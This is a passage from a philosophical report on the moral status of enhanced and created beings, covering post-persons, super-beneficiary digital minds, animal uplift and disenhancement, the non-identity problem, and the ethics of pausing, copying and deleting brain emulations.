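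Such emergencies are rare, so Agar is more concerned about "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would bring a large benefit. We don't allow lethal experiments on unwilling people, however useful the results, but we do allow them on monkeys. Agar thinks that post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us in the same way, and that our close biological relationship to them would make us ideal subjects.

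Suppose three post-persons have a fatal disease, and researchers can find a cure only through an experiment that will kill five ordinary people who have refused to take part. In a second version, the three are healthy, but the same experiment would give them another century of excellent life. In a third, a post-person and an ordinary person both need a life-saving drug, but there is only one dose.

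| View | Kill five to save three | Kill five to extend three healthy lives | Who gets the only dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-persons have the same status and rights as we do | No | No | Neither has priority |
| Post-persons have stronger rights, but ours stay the same | No | No | Probably the post-person |
| Our rights give way to post-persons' interests | Yes | Yes, if the benefit is large enough | The post-person |
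| All interests count equally, and nobody has rights | Only if the three would lose more than the five | Only if the three would gain more than the five would lose | Whoever would lose more by dying |

The second row shows that post-persons could outrank us without being permitted to experiment on us. Agar's prediction requires the third row. He argues that people are protected from sacrifice by having the highest status of anyone involved, not just by being persons, and that we would lose that position in any dealings with post-persons. As evidence, he points out that we feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys to develop medicines for people.

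But the same practices make sense if carrots and monkeys lack what gives people their rights. Agar's explanation also implies that infecting a few monkeys to develop a vaccine that will benefit only other monkeys is as wrong as infecting unwilling people to help other people, because no being of higher status stands to gain. Few people who accept animal research would agree. It seems more likely that our rights depend on what we are like, in which case the arrival of post-persons would not remove them.

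The drug case is harder. Clarke and Savulescu argue that we should save the cognitively superior being even if we are unsure whether it matters more than we do. If it does, saving the ordinary person would be wrong, and if the two are equal, saving either is permissible, so saving the superior being can't be wrong. This argument works only if nothing else favours the ordinary person, such as a promise or a reason for humans to side with humans. It also doesn't justify the experiment, because killing five people who might be the post-persons' equals risks a terrible wrong.

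### Replies to Agar

Michael Hauskeller rejects both of Agar's claims. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. For example, a rock has no status because nothing we do to it can hurt it. If this is right, calling someone a post-person explains nothing until we know which of their capacities matters and how we should respond to it. A being that could suffer in ways we can't imagine might need special protection, but that wouldn't make our own suffering less important.

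Ingmar Persson accepts that a higher moral status is possible, but in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (Persson 2013) he disputes that its consequences would be so bad. According to Clarke and Savulescu, he argues that we have no moral objection if post-persons sacrifice us only when morality permits it. Agar answers that justice gives priority to the worst off, and that ordinary humans would be worse off than post-persons. But animals would presumably be worse off still, so unless Agar limits this principle to persons, it would require large changes to how we treat animals now.

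Agar also doubts that post-persons would compensate us. If monkeys help researchers develop a treatment for Parkinson's disease, human patients still receive it first. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that people often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. We should therefore compare their world with one in which humans always treated animals as morality requires. Animals in that world might be no worse off than in a world without humans.

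Creating post-persons might not be wrong even if they caused uncompensated harm. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only non-human animals. The people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of them would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it far from clear that adding them would be wrong. Anyone thinking of factory farming may hesitate, but those who would add the people can't object to creating post-persons merely because they would leave us worse off.

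In *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, Crutchfield argues that we should create post-persons for our own sake. Morally enhanced post-persons would be at least as good as the best people we know, such as Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who risked his life to help Jews hide from the Nazis. People like Socha put others' interests before their own, so we could expect post-persons to look after ours. This argument holds only if the enhancement improves their morals as well as their intelligence. Generous people may also be more willing to sacrifice themselves than to let others die. But a post-person who would never harm us for personal gain might still think it right to harm us to save other post-persons.

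*The perils of post-persons* (2013) argues that post-persons are easier to conceive of than Agar suggests and more threatening than he allows. Terrill thinks that people who base status on respect are committed to ranking post-persons higher, and suggests that we respond by strengthening protections for beings with lower status. That would help animals whether or not post-persons ever exist.

### Beings that gain more from the same resources

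Douglas raised a problem for DeGrazia's preferred view, on which all sentient beings have equal moral status. Enhanced beings might have more interests than we do, or stronger ones, and so have more to gain. We could therefore owe them much more, even if their status is no higher than ours.

Robert Nozick imagined the most extreme version in 1974, a "utility monster" that gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient", roughly what others mean by a post-person.

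Suppose that a health service can spend £10,000 on an ordinary patient, who will gain 2 units of wellbeing, or on a super-beneficiary, who will gain 200. If we multiply each benefit by the recipient's moral status, and both patients have a status of 1, the benefits weigh 2 and 200. A super-patient might also gain only 2 units, but with a status of 100 that benefit would weigh 200. Someone who chooses only by weighted benefit would fund the super-beneficiary or the super-patient ahead of the ordinary patient, but only the super-patient's claim depends on higher status.

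Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds, including uploads, could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. Besides running faster than brains, they might have much stronger pleasures. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal could add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. A designed mind could have pleasures as intense as those pains, or perhaps even more intense.

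*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also counts cheap copying and low living costs as routes to super-beneficiaries. For example, the energy that sustains one human for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper seems to confuse one being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so together. This is a fair complaint about the term, since none of the ten need be a super-beneficiary, but the distinction would hardly matter to a human who needed the energy.

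Such beings may not appear soon. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked what share of digital minds' welfare, ten years after the first digital mind is created, would belong to individuals with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Many respondents doubted that such beings could appear so quickly, and some saw little commercial reason to make them.

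One reply to the moral problem is that rights like those DeGrazia and Millum attribute to persons could protect the five people in the experiment, however much the three stood to gain. But such rights do not determine how to divide public money. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. If the digital minds multiplied fast enough, each payment could fall below what a human needs to live.

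Another reply is to give extra weight to the wellbeing of the worse off. For this to work in the health service example, a unit of wellbeing for the ordinary patient would have to count more than 100 times as much as one for the super-beneficiary. That much priority might be reasonable if the patient were in agony, but it is hard to defend for someone who is already doing fairly well.

We could also avoid making super-beneficiaries, as Agar recommends for post-persons. Some philosophers think we have duties only to people who exist, and so no duty to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Weaker versions can give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

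Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing would lose very little by agreeing. Humans could also do well if digital minds greatly increased total resources. With a millionfold increase, humanity's share would be 100 times everything it has today. The proposal is much less attractive without that growth, and it works only if humans can rely on far more numerous and capable beings to keep the agreement.

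### Where evidence could help

To accept post-persons, Buchanan would have to either give up the premise that more of the same capacity never raises moral status or grant that enhancement could add a new capacity that raises it. DeGrazia can avoid accepting them only by giving up the belief that humans have higher moral status than other animals. Agar could give up his claim about why people have rights and still believe in post-persons, but he would lose his main reason for fearing them. Super-beneficiaries are a problem for anyone who thinks that equal gains in wellbeing count equally, whoever receives them.

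Experiments could show whether enhanced minds have new capacities, how much they enjoy their lives, and whether they keep promises to weaker beings. The last two findings would matter a great deal when deciding whether to create super-beneficiaries. But no experiment could show that a capacity raises moral status, because people who agreed about everything a being could do might still disagree about whether it had higher moral status than they did.

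Agar thinks there could be indirect evidence, because we could ask the enhanced beings. He accepts that 0.999 recurring equals 1 because better mathematicians tell him so, though it still seems absurd to him. He thinks we should similarly defer to sincere beings who reason about morality better than we do. But post-persons would be judging their own importance, as humans do when they rank themselves above animals, whereas mathematicians have nothing to gain from that equation. Post-persons might also disagree, as they do in DeGrazia's story. Their testimony would be more convincing if they all agreed that they were our equals, since they would then be giving up a privilege.

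## Whether enhancing or reducing an animal's mind is good for the animal

The debate about post-persons is mostly about what they might do to the rest of us, but with animals, people also need to ask whether the change would be good for the animal. Some writers support uplift, which means raising animals' mental capacities far above what is normal for their species. Others propose disenhancement, which means removing capacities, such as the capacity to suffer, from animals that people will probably continue to keep in bad conditions. Both groups argue that the changes they propose would be good for the animals.

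### The case for uplift

George Dvorsky (2006), a co-founder of the Toronto Transhumanist Association, argues that people will have a duty to share enhancement with other intelligent animals. He thinks it would be negligent and even hypocritical to make ourselves healthier, cleverer and longer-lived but leave them behind. In his view, once an ape counts as a person, refusing to enhance it would be like offering enhancement to some humans and denying it to others.

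Dvorsky builds on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that justice requires a fair distribution of "primary goods", things such as liberty and income that anyone would want whatever their other aims. Dvorsky thinks uplift will become a new primary good. He also uses Rawls's "original position" to answer the worry that animals cannot consent. In the original position, people choose the rules of society without knowing who they will be. Presumably, someone who might turn out to be a chimpanzee would want chimpanzees to have the chance of a richer mental life.

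But the people choosing in the original position can already reason and plan, so they would naturally want to keep those abilities. An ordinary chimpanzee has no use for an income and may have none for philosophy. Dvorsky says that uplifted animals stand to gain everything humans have come to value, but this doesn't show that those things would be good for a chimpanzee. He also cites episodes in which one human society sped up another's development, and calls them sobering and edifying. Colonisers who claimed to be improving other peoples often took their land, so this history is a reason to distrust those who claim to improve others. Dvorsky accepts that people could abuse uplift and create miserable lives, and he wants animals to have legal personhood as a safeguard.

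In *Should we enhance animals?*, Chan (2009) treats the animal's own interests as central to what counts as enhancing it. A cow that gives more milk may be worth more to the farmer, but she is no better off and may be in more pain. Chan argues that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, enhancing animals can be one too, provided that the change benefits the animal overall. Someone who denies that anybody has a duty to enhance humans can accept this argument without accepting a duty to enhance animals.

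If a child had the cognitive abilities of a chimpanzee, and a safe treatment could give the child ordinary human abilities, most parents would feel obliged to use it. If their reason is simply that the child's life would go better, a chimpanzee that would gain as much seems to have the same claim to it. McMahan would reply that the child has suffered a misfortune and the chimpanzee has not. That difference may not matter much, because parents also teach their children to read, although illiteracy is no misfortune for a toddler. A bigger difference is that the treated child would grow up among people with similar abilities.

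Chan and Harris (2011), in *Does a Fish Need a Bicycle?*, shift attention from altering animals for human purposes to making the animals' lives better. Campos Serena (2016), in *The Ethics of Enhancement*, adds that consistency requires the debate about enhancement to include all sentient animals. This seems right in that anyone who excludes some of them should give a reason. It leaves open whether a cleverer animal would be happier, since a macaque that can look forward to a treat can also dread an injection.

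### What uplift would cost the animals

Even if an uplifted chimpanzee had a wonderful life, many animals would probably have to suffer and die first. Most of the macaques with the human gene MCPH1 died before anyone could test them, and adding that gene was a tiny change compared with uplift. The article *Animal Personhood* objects to painful and demeaning experiments, lasting decades or centuries, in which some animals might "prove" themselves worthy of being called persons. Dvorsky himself expects laboratories to test enhancement technologies on animals before using them on people, so the first animals may be enhanced for people's benefit rather than their own.

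Doctors may enrol a sick child in a risky trial if the child has a good chance of benefiting. The first animals in an uplift programme would not be sick, and most of the benefit would go to later animals. Someone who adds up gains and losses could still approve if the later lives were good enough. But if the programme never began, the early animals would escape real suffering, and the later ones would lose nothing they already had or wanted.

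It can be right to help an animal that cannot consent, as when a vet treats a dog's bad tooth. But the dog already wants to eat without pain, whereas uplift would change what an animal wants. The uplifted animal might well say afterwards that it was glad, but the procedure would have produced that judgement, much as a conversion produces a convert's gratitude. Its approval would still be some evidence that uplift was good for it, since we give weight to people's approval of their schooling even though schooling shaped the values they judge it by. The evidence would be stronger if the animal remembered its old life and could say what it missed.

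Companionship may be the hardest thing to provide. A single uplifted chimpanzee, like a lone enhanced macaque, would have no companion of its own kind. Uplifting a whole group would help, but if their young did not inherit the change, the parents would raise ordinary chimpanzees that could never follow their conversation. If the young did inherit it, the makers would have created a new people, who would need somewhere to live and a say in how others treated them. Dvorsky hopes that uplifted animals would join human society, but he gives no assurance that humans would welcome them, the assurance Streiffer asked for in the case of the enhanced monkey.

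Chan's requirement that the animal benefit overall seems to be the right test. It is hard to see how the first attempts at uplift could pass it.

### Blind chickens and pigs that do not mind pain

The philosopher Paul Thompson introduced the term "animal disenhancement" in 2008 for altering animals to suit their environment instead of improving the environment. His best-known example is the blind chicken. Hens in crowded sheds peck and sometimes eat one another, so farmers often cut off part of their beaks. Blind hens seem to cope better with crowding, and a farmer could breed them for this reason.

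*Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* describes two approaches that Thompson distinguished. "Dumbing down" starts with a whole animal and removes a capacity, such as sight. "Building up" starts with cells and grows meat or something similar that never has a mind. Growing meat from cells troubles people less, since on most views there is no one who could be wronged. By the same reasoning, people should be less troubled by "football birds", imagined creatures that would grow as chickens do but have no higher brain function, yet many find them disturbing.

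In 2009, Adam Shriver made the most direct case for disenhancement, arguing that farmers should replace their livestock with animals engineered not to mind pain. His proposal relies on a distinction between two parts of pain, which Devolder and Eggel (2019) describe in *No Pain, No Gain?*. The sensory part is the pain's location, intensity and quality, such as burning or throbbing. It depends on the somatosensory cortex, which also processes touch. The affective part is how unpleasant the pain is, and scientists associate it with the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. The unpleasantness can lessen while the sensation remains, as when a patient on morphine still feels the pain but minds it much less.

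Shriver's plan is to weaken the affective part and leave the sensory part alone:

1. Nerve cells in the anterior cingulate cortex use a signalling molecule called cAMP. Two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, help to make it. The region also contains a lot of a small protein fragment called P311.
2. Researchers have bred "knockout" mice that lack the enzymes or P311. These mice still react to a sudden painful stimulus, but they seem less troubled by pain, particularly when it persists.
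3. If the same molecules do similar work in other mammals, engineers could make cows and pigs that pull away from something sharp but do not suffer from a lasting wound.

The second step depends on inferring a mouse's feelings from its behaviour, which is difficult for the same reasons as it was with the xenocortical mice. It would help to know whether a knockout mouse still avoids a place where something hurt it. The third step is an assumption about mammals, so the evidence is weakest for chickens, which farms use in the greatest numbers. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* puts the number of land animals slaughtered for food each year in the United States at more than 10 billion, and most of those are chickens.

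Pain is only part of what makes a factory farm bad. A pig that did not mind its sores might still be frightened, thirsty or bored. Engineers trying to reduce its pain would also have to avoid dulling its pleasures. Devolder and Eggel cite findings about two genes, FAAH and FAAH-OUT, which suggest it may be possible to reduce pain without losing good experiences.

Devolder and Eggel extend the proposal to the roughly 12 million animals that scientists use each year in the European Union. Critics worry that animals that mind pain less would injure themselves more. Devolder and Eggel reply that the animals would still flinch and guard a wound, because their response to sudden pain would remain intact. They are more concerned that staff would handle such animals carelessly, and accept that this would be a strong reason against the proposal if the animals ended up worse off. They think the best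 objection is that many experiments would give misleading results in animals that do not suffer normally.

### Why people object even if suffering falls

Thompson called disenhancement a conundrum because the leading theories of animal ethics seem to allow it, while most people feel that it is wrong. Racine, in *Commentary on "Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement"*, sets out the utilitarian argument that if the aim is to reduce suffering, and disenhancement does so, then it is a duty. Tom Regan's theory of rights protects subjects-of-a-life, so it does not protect a bird with no mental life. Bernard Rollin thought it acceptable to change an animal's nature if the new animals were no more likely to suffer than the old.

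Some critics say that disenhancement violates an animal's dignity or the integrity of its species. But if sight only makes a hen's life more frightening, it is hard to explain why being blind would make her worse off just because other hens can see. Others object to the motives behind disenhancement. According to *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement*, the philosopher Adam Henschke argued that its real purpose in industrial farming is to protect profits while reducing criticism, and that anyone who wanted to reduce suffering could do so better by ending industrial farming.

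*Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* responds that an individual scientist may sincerely want to help the animals. She cannot shut down the company that employs her, but it might let her develop a pig that suffers less. This is a fair defence of the scientist, but a weaker one of a government that allows disenhancement, because a government can also require more space and better housing.

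*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* compares disenhancing animals with disenhancing humans. Suppose a factory owner gave workers a drug that stopped them minding their burns, because it cost less than fitting safety guards to the machines. The workers would suffer less, but the owner would still be wronging them, because he owed them a safe workplace. If farmers owe animals decent conditions, altering a pig so that it feels no pain is a similar wrong. This seems to be the most convincing explanation of why people object to disenhancement, and it does not depend on dignity or disgust. It leaves a hard choice if nobody is going to improve the conditions, because the workers would be even worse off with the burns and no drug.

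Devolder and Eggel compare disenhancement to giving methadone to people addicted to heroin, which reduces harm while the underlying problem continues. Critics reply that disenhancement might prolong the problem by easing people's consciences. Devolder and Eggel answer that it was right to improve the lives of slaves when there was no clear evidence that this would significantly delay abolition. They think the risk of delay is smaller for research than for farming, because ending animal experiments is an eventual goal of European law, but ending factory farming is not.

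Shriver has since questioned the word "disenhancement" in *The Welfarist Account of Disenhancement as Applied to Nonhuman Animals*. He proposes that a change disenhances an animal only if it reduces the animal's chance of a good life in its circumstances. Removing a cow's horns would be a disenhancement where horns keep off a harmful parasite, but not where the parasite is absent. By the same test, blindness might enhance a hen in a crowded shed but disenhance her in an orchard. The two sides disagree about the blind hen because supporters treat the shed as fixed, while opponents compare her life with the one she could have had outside it.

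### Whether moral status is good for the one who has it

Uplift might raise an animal's moral status, and drastic disenhancement might lower it. In *Is Moral Status Good for You?*, Thomas Douglas asks whether such a change would itself benefit or harm the animal, apart from its other effects. For simplicity, he treats a being's moral status as the overall strength of its basic moral rights.

Rights seem obviously good for those who have them. A legal right to run one's own life protects people from others who would run it for them, and slaves are worse off without it. But a government can take away a slave's legal right while the slave still has every interest in being free. Douglas suspects that moral rights are different. If having a certain kind of interest is enough to give a being a moral right, nobody can remove the right without also removing the interest. So in practice we have to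 compare a pig that has both the interest and the right with a pig that has neither, rather than ask whether a pig would be better off with an extra moral right and the same interests.

Douglas imagines a pig gaining the ability to enjoy natural beauty. The pig would gain an interest in seeing natural beauty, and perhaps a right to see it, and would be better off because it might now have a pleasure it could not have before. If the pig instead gained only the ability to feel humiliated, it would gain a right against humiliation but be worse off, because someone might now humiliate it. In both cases the new ability makes the pig better or worse off, and the right only affects how likely the pig is to enjoy the pleasure or suffer the humiliation.

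Higher moral status may even be bad for the animal that has it. Many people would rather be injured in an accident than suffer the same injury from an attacker. One explanation is that the attack also harms the victim by violating their rights. If engineers enhanced pigs so that they had a person's right to run their own lives, and farmers went on treating them as they do now, the pigs would suffer a kind of harm that ordinary pigs cannot. Douglas compares this to having expensive tastes, because the more moral status a being has, the harder it is for others to give it what it is due.

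Douglas also considers whether moral status is good in itself, as pleasure is. He imagines discovering that chimpanzees have always had full moral status, when nothing about their treatment will change, and he does not feel glad for them. He is most inclined to accept that status makes its holder more vulnerable. That would be a reason against uplift, but a good enough new ability could outweigh it.

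The vulnerability argument needs careful handling because it would also seem to favour lowering an animal's status so that nobody could violate its rights. If a farmer keeps self-governing pigs in crates, letting them out is a much better way to avoid wronging them than lowering their status.

### Animals that would not otherwise have existed

So far the argument has assumed that the same animal could have had either mind. This assumption fails when engineers and breeders make their changes before the animal exists, as they often do. Meat eaters sometimes rely on this when they say that farming does animals no harm because the animals would otherwise never have lived. *Animal Agriculture and the Non-Identity Problem* (Dorf, 2018) connects this defence to a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous.

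In a standard version, a woman has a short illness that would probably leave any child she conceived now with a serious disability. If she waited three months, she could have a healthy child. She does not wait, and her child has a disability but a life well worth living. Most people think she should have waited. Yet if she had, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, so her decision did not make this child worse off.

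Palmer (2012), in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, applies this to pedigree dogs. A breeder could mate a bulldog with another breed and get healthy mongrels, but chooses to produce bulldogs that struggle to breathe. If harming a dog means making it worse off than it would otherwise have been, the breeder has not harmed the bulldogs, because the healthy puppies would have been different dogs.

Palmer makes the same point about Thompson's chickens. Critics cannot say that breeding a hen to be blind took away her sight, since she could never have had any, and supporters cannot say that she is better off blind, since a sighted hen in the same shed would have been a different bird. This reasoning also applies to uplift, so engineers who designed a clever ape before conception would not have benefited that ape by making it clever.

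A lot therefore depends on when the change happens.

| When the change happens | Could this animal have existed without it? | Can it leave the animal worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| After birth, as with a brain implant | Yes | Yes |
| In an existing embryo, as with the MCPH1 macaques | Yes, if the embryo and the adult are the same animal | Yes, on the same condition |
| Before conception, as with selective breeding | No, a different animal would have lived | No, on the usual meaning of harm |

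Palmer admits it is hard to accept that blinding a chick in the egg could harm it while breeding a chick to be blind could not, when the two birds would live identical lives.

One response is to redefine harm. Harman argues that an act can harm a being by putting it in a bad state, such as pain, even if the only alternative was for it not to exist. On this view, the breeder does harm the bulldog. But every animal will feel some pain, so breeding any animal harms it, and we still need to explain when the good in its life makes up for this.

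Another reply is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. A world with wheezing bulldogs is worse than one with the same number of healthy mongrels. Utilitarians can easily accept this, but it is much harder for someone who thinks that every wrong violates somebody's rights. The reply also becomes awkward if more happiness is always better, whoever has it, because farmers might then have a duty to keep breeding animals with barely pleasant lives as long as each one added a little to the total.

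The puzzle is less useful to farmers than it first appears. It covers only animals whose lives are worth living, and many animals on factory farms may have lives so bad that it would have been better never to create them. It also covers only the decision to create an animal. Once a hen has hatched, keeping her in a shed instead of an orchard makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Nobody would excuse a couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery, even though they could truthfully say that the child would not otherwise exist.

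### What makers owe to what they make

Parents owe their child food, shelter and affection, even if they did the child no harm by having it. They knowingly brought a needy being into the world, so they are responsible for meeting its needs before strangers are. Schwitzgebel and Garza, who defended equal consideration for conscious artificial beings, similarly argued that people would probably owe such beings more than they owe human strangers, because people would be responsible for the artificial beings' existence and for much of what they are like.

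If this applies to animals, it avoids much of the non-identity problem. A laboratory that created a clever ape would owe it care and company, whether or not creating the ape harmed it. This duty would not raise the ape's moral status.

Depending on people may matter more for altered animals than for ordinary ones. According to *Palmer, Ch 7*, a set of notes on Palmer's work, domestication is not in itself a harm, partly because animals do not feel humiliated by depending on people or resent their lower position. An uplifted ape might feel both humiliation and resentment. Its makers would then have to give it more and more control over its own life, as parents do with a teenager, and eventually let it refuse to take part in their research.

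A critic could say that parental duties come from taking on the role of a parent, since adoptive parents have them and sperm donors usually do not. Laboratories and farms would still have duties on this account, because they take custody of the animals they make. The maker is harder to identify when a company pays for the work, a university carries it out and another laboratory buys the animals. Those involved could agree in advance on who will pay for the animals' care if the project ends.

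Makers can also choose how much their creations will need. A painless pig is cheaper to look after than an ordinary one, so a duty of care might encourage companies to design animals that need very little. That would be harmless if the animals were content and missed out on nothing they could have enjoyed, but much less acceptable if a company removed a pig's interest in other pigs just to save the cost of a larger pen.

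The duty would be greatest for an uplifted ape. A captive chimpanzee can live for more than fifty years, far longer than most research grants last. A laboratory that could not provide suitable company and a home for that long would have a strong reason not to create an uplifted ape.

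## What would be owed to an uploaded person or animal

An upload would need electricity, working hardware and an operator who does not delete it. From here on, this report assumes that uploads are conscious, which biological naturalists deny. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat them. In the wording BioEdge quotes, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the care due to a mouse, and an emulated person the care due to a person.

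The principle allows for contrary evidence. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives the example of an emulation whose internal electrical activity looks nothing like the living animal's, which would suggest that it is not a close copy.

The virtual flies that spread online in September 2026 are an easy case. Researchers had just released a map of the 166,000 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) describes hundreds of demonstrations, including one that connects a model of the fly to a Super Mario game. Webb thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, but has a nagging feeling that something is wrong. Mineault reports that the fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber barely used its vision, because its maker had overtrained it on one song. That is good evidence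 against treating it like a living fly. An accurate emulation of a mouse would be much harder to dismiss.

### Virtual laboratory animals

Emulated animals appeal to researchers partly because they could replace living ones in experiments. Schons thinks new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though a map is only the first step towards an emulation. Sandberg asks us to imagine pinching a laboratory rat's tail, then putting on virtual reality gloves and pinching an emulated rat's tail. If the emulated rat feels the same pain, replacing the living rat with it does not reduce suffering.

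Software could make gentler methods possible, however. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers that leave out the signals corresponding to pain. They might work better than real drugs, but like disenhancing living research animals, they could make results misleading and would do nothing for fear or boredom. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* mentions that virtual environments might be too dull for the minds living in them.

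Laboratories also use humane endpoints, which are signs chosen in advance for when to end an experiment to spare an animal further suffering. Staff usually watch for signs such as weight loss. Ending the experiment often means killing the animal. With an emulation, a program could monitor every neuron and pause the run as soon as the activity resembled that of a mouse in distress. Researchers could then restore the emulated mouse to its state before the experiment.

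Restoring an uploaded mouse from a backup would not undo what it had already felt. If a laboratory ran the same painful hour fifty times from one backup, it would cause fifty hours of pain, even if it then restored the mouse once more and the mouse remembered none of them.

Bostrom (2018) suggests in *The Interests of Digital Minds* that something like the Three Rs should guide research on digital subjects. Reducing the number of animals might be the hardest of the three to enforce. A living mouse costs money to breed and house, so researchers already have a reason to use few. Once someone has made an emulated mouse, another thousand would cost little more than the computing time.

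The principle of analogy is least helpful with faulty early versions. A copy of a healthy, calm mouse could be in constant terror because a few settings are wrong, and anyone who assumed that it felt what the original felt would miss this. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared building the first conscious machines to engineering infants with mental deficits for research, which no ethics committee would approve.

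In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine how this might happen with a human emulation. A company builds "Emma" by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjusts her by trial and error. Her mind goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before it is even as coherent as a dreaming or psychotic person's. The figure is fictional, but it illustrates how much confused experience a fast computer could produce before anyone had a working product.

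Sandberg thinks people would have a duty to look after damaged emulations. MercatorNet quotes his argument that if we may not pull the plug on a human, we may not do it to an emulation in the same condition, and that we could end up with many emulated patients. He is unsure whether their makers could store them while trying to build something better. Storage seems defensible if an emulation is suffering and nobody can yet repair it, because pausing it stops the pain and keeps the chance of a cure. But being able to store damaged emulations would be a poor excuse for making more of them.

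### Deleting, pausing and restoring

Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is bad for several connected reasons, including that it may involve suffering and that it irreversibly ends someone's experience and identity. With uploads, these harms can occur separately. If Rosa's upload makes a backup on Sunday night, a fire destroys the computer on Thursday, and a technician restores her from the backup on Friday, she loses her memories since Sunday night. Sandberg calls this kind of loss a partial death.

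| What happens to the upload | What it loses | Closest familiar case |
|---|---|---|
| A pause of one night | Almost nothing | Dreamless sleep |
| A pause of thirty years | Those years with the people it knows | A long coma |
| Deletion, then restoration from Sunday's backup | Everything since Sunday | Amnesia or death, depending on the view of identity |
| Deletion of one copy while another runs | Whatever that copy had done and become since the two separated | None |
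| Deletion of every copy and backup | Its whole future | Death |

If Rosa's survival depends on her memories and character, she lost four days in the fire. If it depends on an unbroken process, the upload that was running on Thursday is dead, and someone very like her woke up on Friday. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation, notes an argument that it might be permissible to delete a branch of a person as long as the memories persist. The argument is most plausible for a copy that has run for a minute. A copy that has run for ten years may have friends, plans and a marriage that the other copy knows nothing about, and deleting it looks much more like killing someone.

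Backups also make some dangerous experiments seem less bad. An upload might volunteer for a painful and fatal test, knowing someone would restore it afterwards with no memory of the test. Sandberg leaves open whether this would be moral, and notes that current rules on self-experimentation would forbid it. The upload should at least be able to stop the test partway through. The restored version will feel none of the pain, so its willingness to go ahead is weak evidence of what the version being tested can bear.

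Pausing an upload is harmless only if someone restarts it soon enough. If an operator pauses Rosa's upload over an unpaid bill and never restarts it, Rosa loses as much as if the operator had deleted her. If the operator restarts her after thirty years, she may find that her husband has died.

### Whether the upload is the original person

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) considers uploading by gradual replacement as well as by scanning. Gradual replacement looks more like survival, since nobody appears or disappears along the way. But suppose Rosa's scan had left her alive and healthy. She would have woken up in the clinic while her upload woke up in the computer, and she would hardly have agreed to die just because the upload would live on. In that case the upload seems to be someone else, and it is hard to see how destroying her brain would have turned it into her.

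Derek Parfit thought that identity matters less than people suppose. In his view, we should care about whether someone in the future will be connected to us by memory, character and intention. The upload has those connections whether or not it is strictly Rosa. A person who accepts this may have good reason to choose uploading even if the scan is fatal.

Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether an emulation needs a copy of the original body to keep the person's identity and memories, or whether any adequate body would do. Those who think identity depends on the brain reply that it holds long-term memories and personality, while the rest of the body mostly affects passing states such as moods. If so, a simulated body would only have to exchange signals with the brain in a way the brain could adapt to.

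Asking the upload could not settle whether it was the original person. As one respondent to the biostasis survey pointed out, a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving this way would by definition still be enthusiastic. An accurate copy of a sceptic would presumably deny being the original.

Because most proposed methods destroy the brain, Sandberg compares uploading to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A patient with a week to live has much less to lose by trying it than a healthy 30-year-old. On some views of identity, the procedure simply kills the patient, so doctors should ask for the kind of consent they would need if death were certain.

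Consent given before the scan does not cover what happens to the upload afterwards. Suppose Rosa signed a form allowing researchers to experiment on her emulation. If the upload is Rosa, she can change her mind, as anyone in a medical trial can. If it is a new person, Rosa had no right to sign for another adult. Either way, the researchers have to ask the upload. The need to ask is even clearer with Emma, because she is not any of the thousands of people who agreed to the scans that made her.

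Whether the upload is Rosa affects what it owes and owns. If it is Rosa, it presumably keeps her savings, debts and marriage, but a new person may begin life with no money, even though it vividly remembers a house that now belongs to someone else.

### Counting copies

Suppose a thousand computers run identical emulations of one mouse in pain, in identical virtual cages. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether this produces a thousand pains or one. He calls the view that each run has its own experience "Duplication" and the view that identical runs share a single experience "Unification".

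Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and neither would torturing someone if a brain in exactly the same state existed somewhere else. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then ever add any pain to the world.

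He also argues that Unification would undermine our reason to trust scientific measurements. Scientists measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a false reading of 3.1 degrees. We can trust our reading because far more observers get the right answer than a wrong one. But under Unification, identical experiences count only once however many people have them, so the right reading would be no more common than the wrong one.

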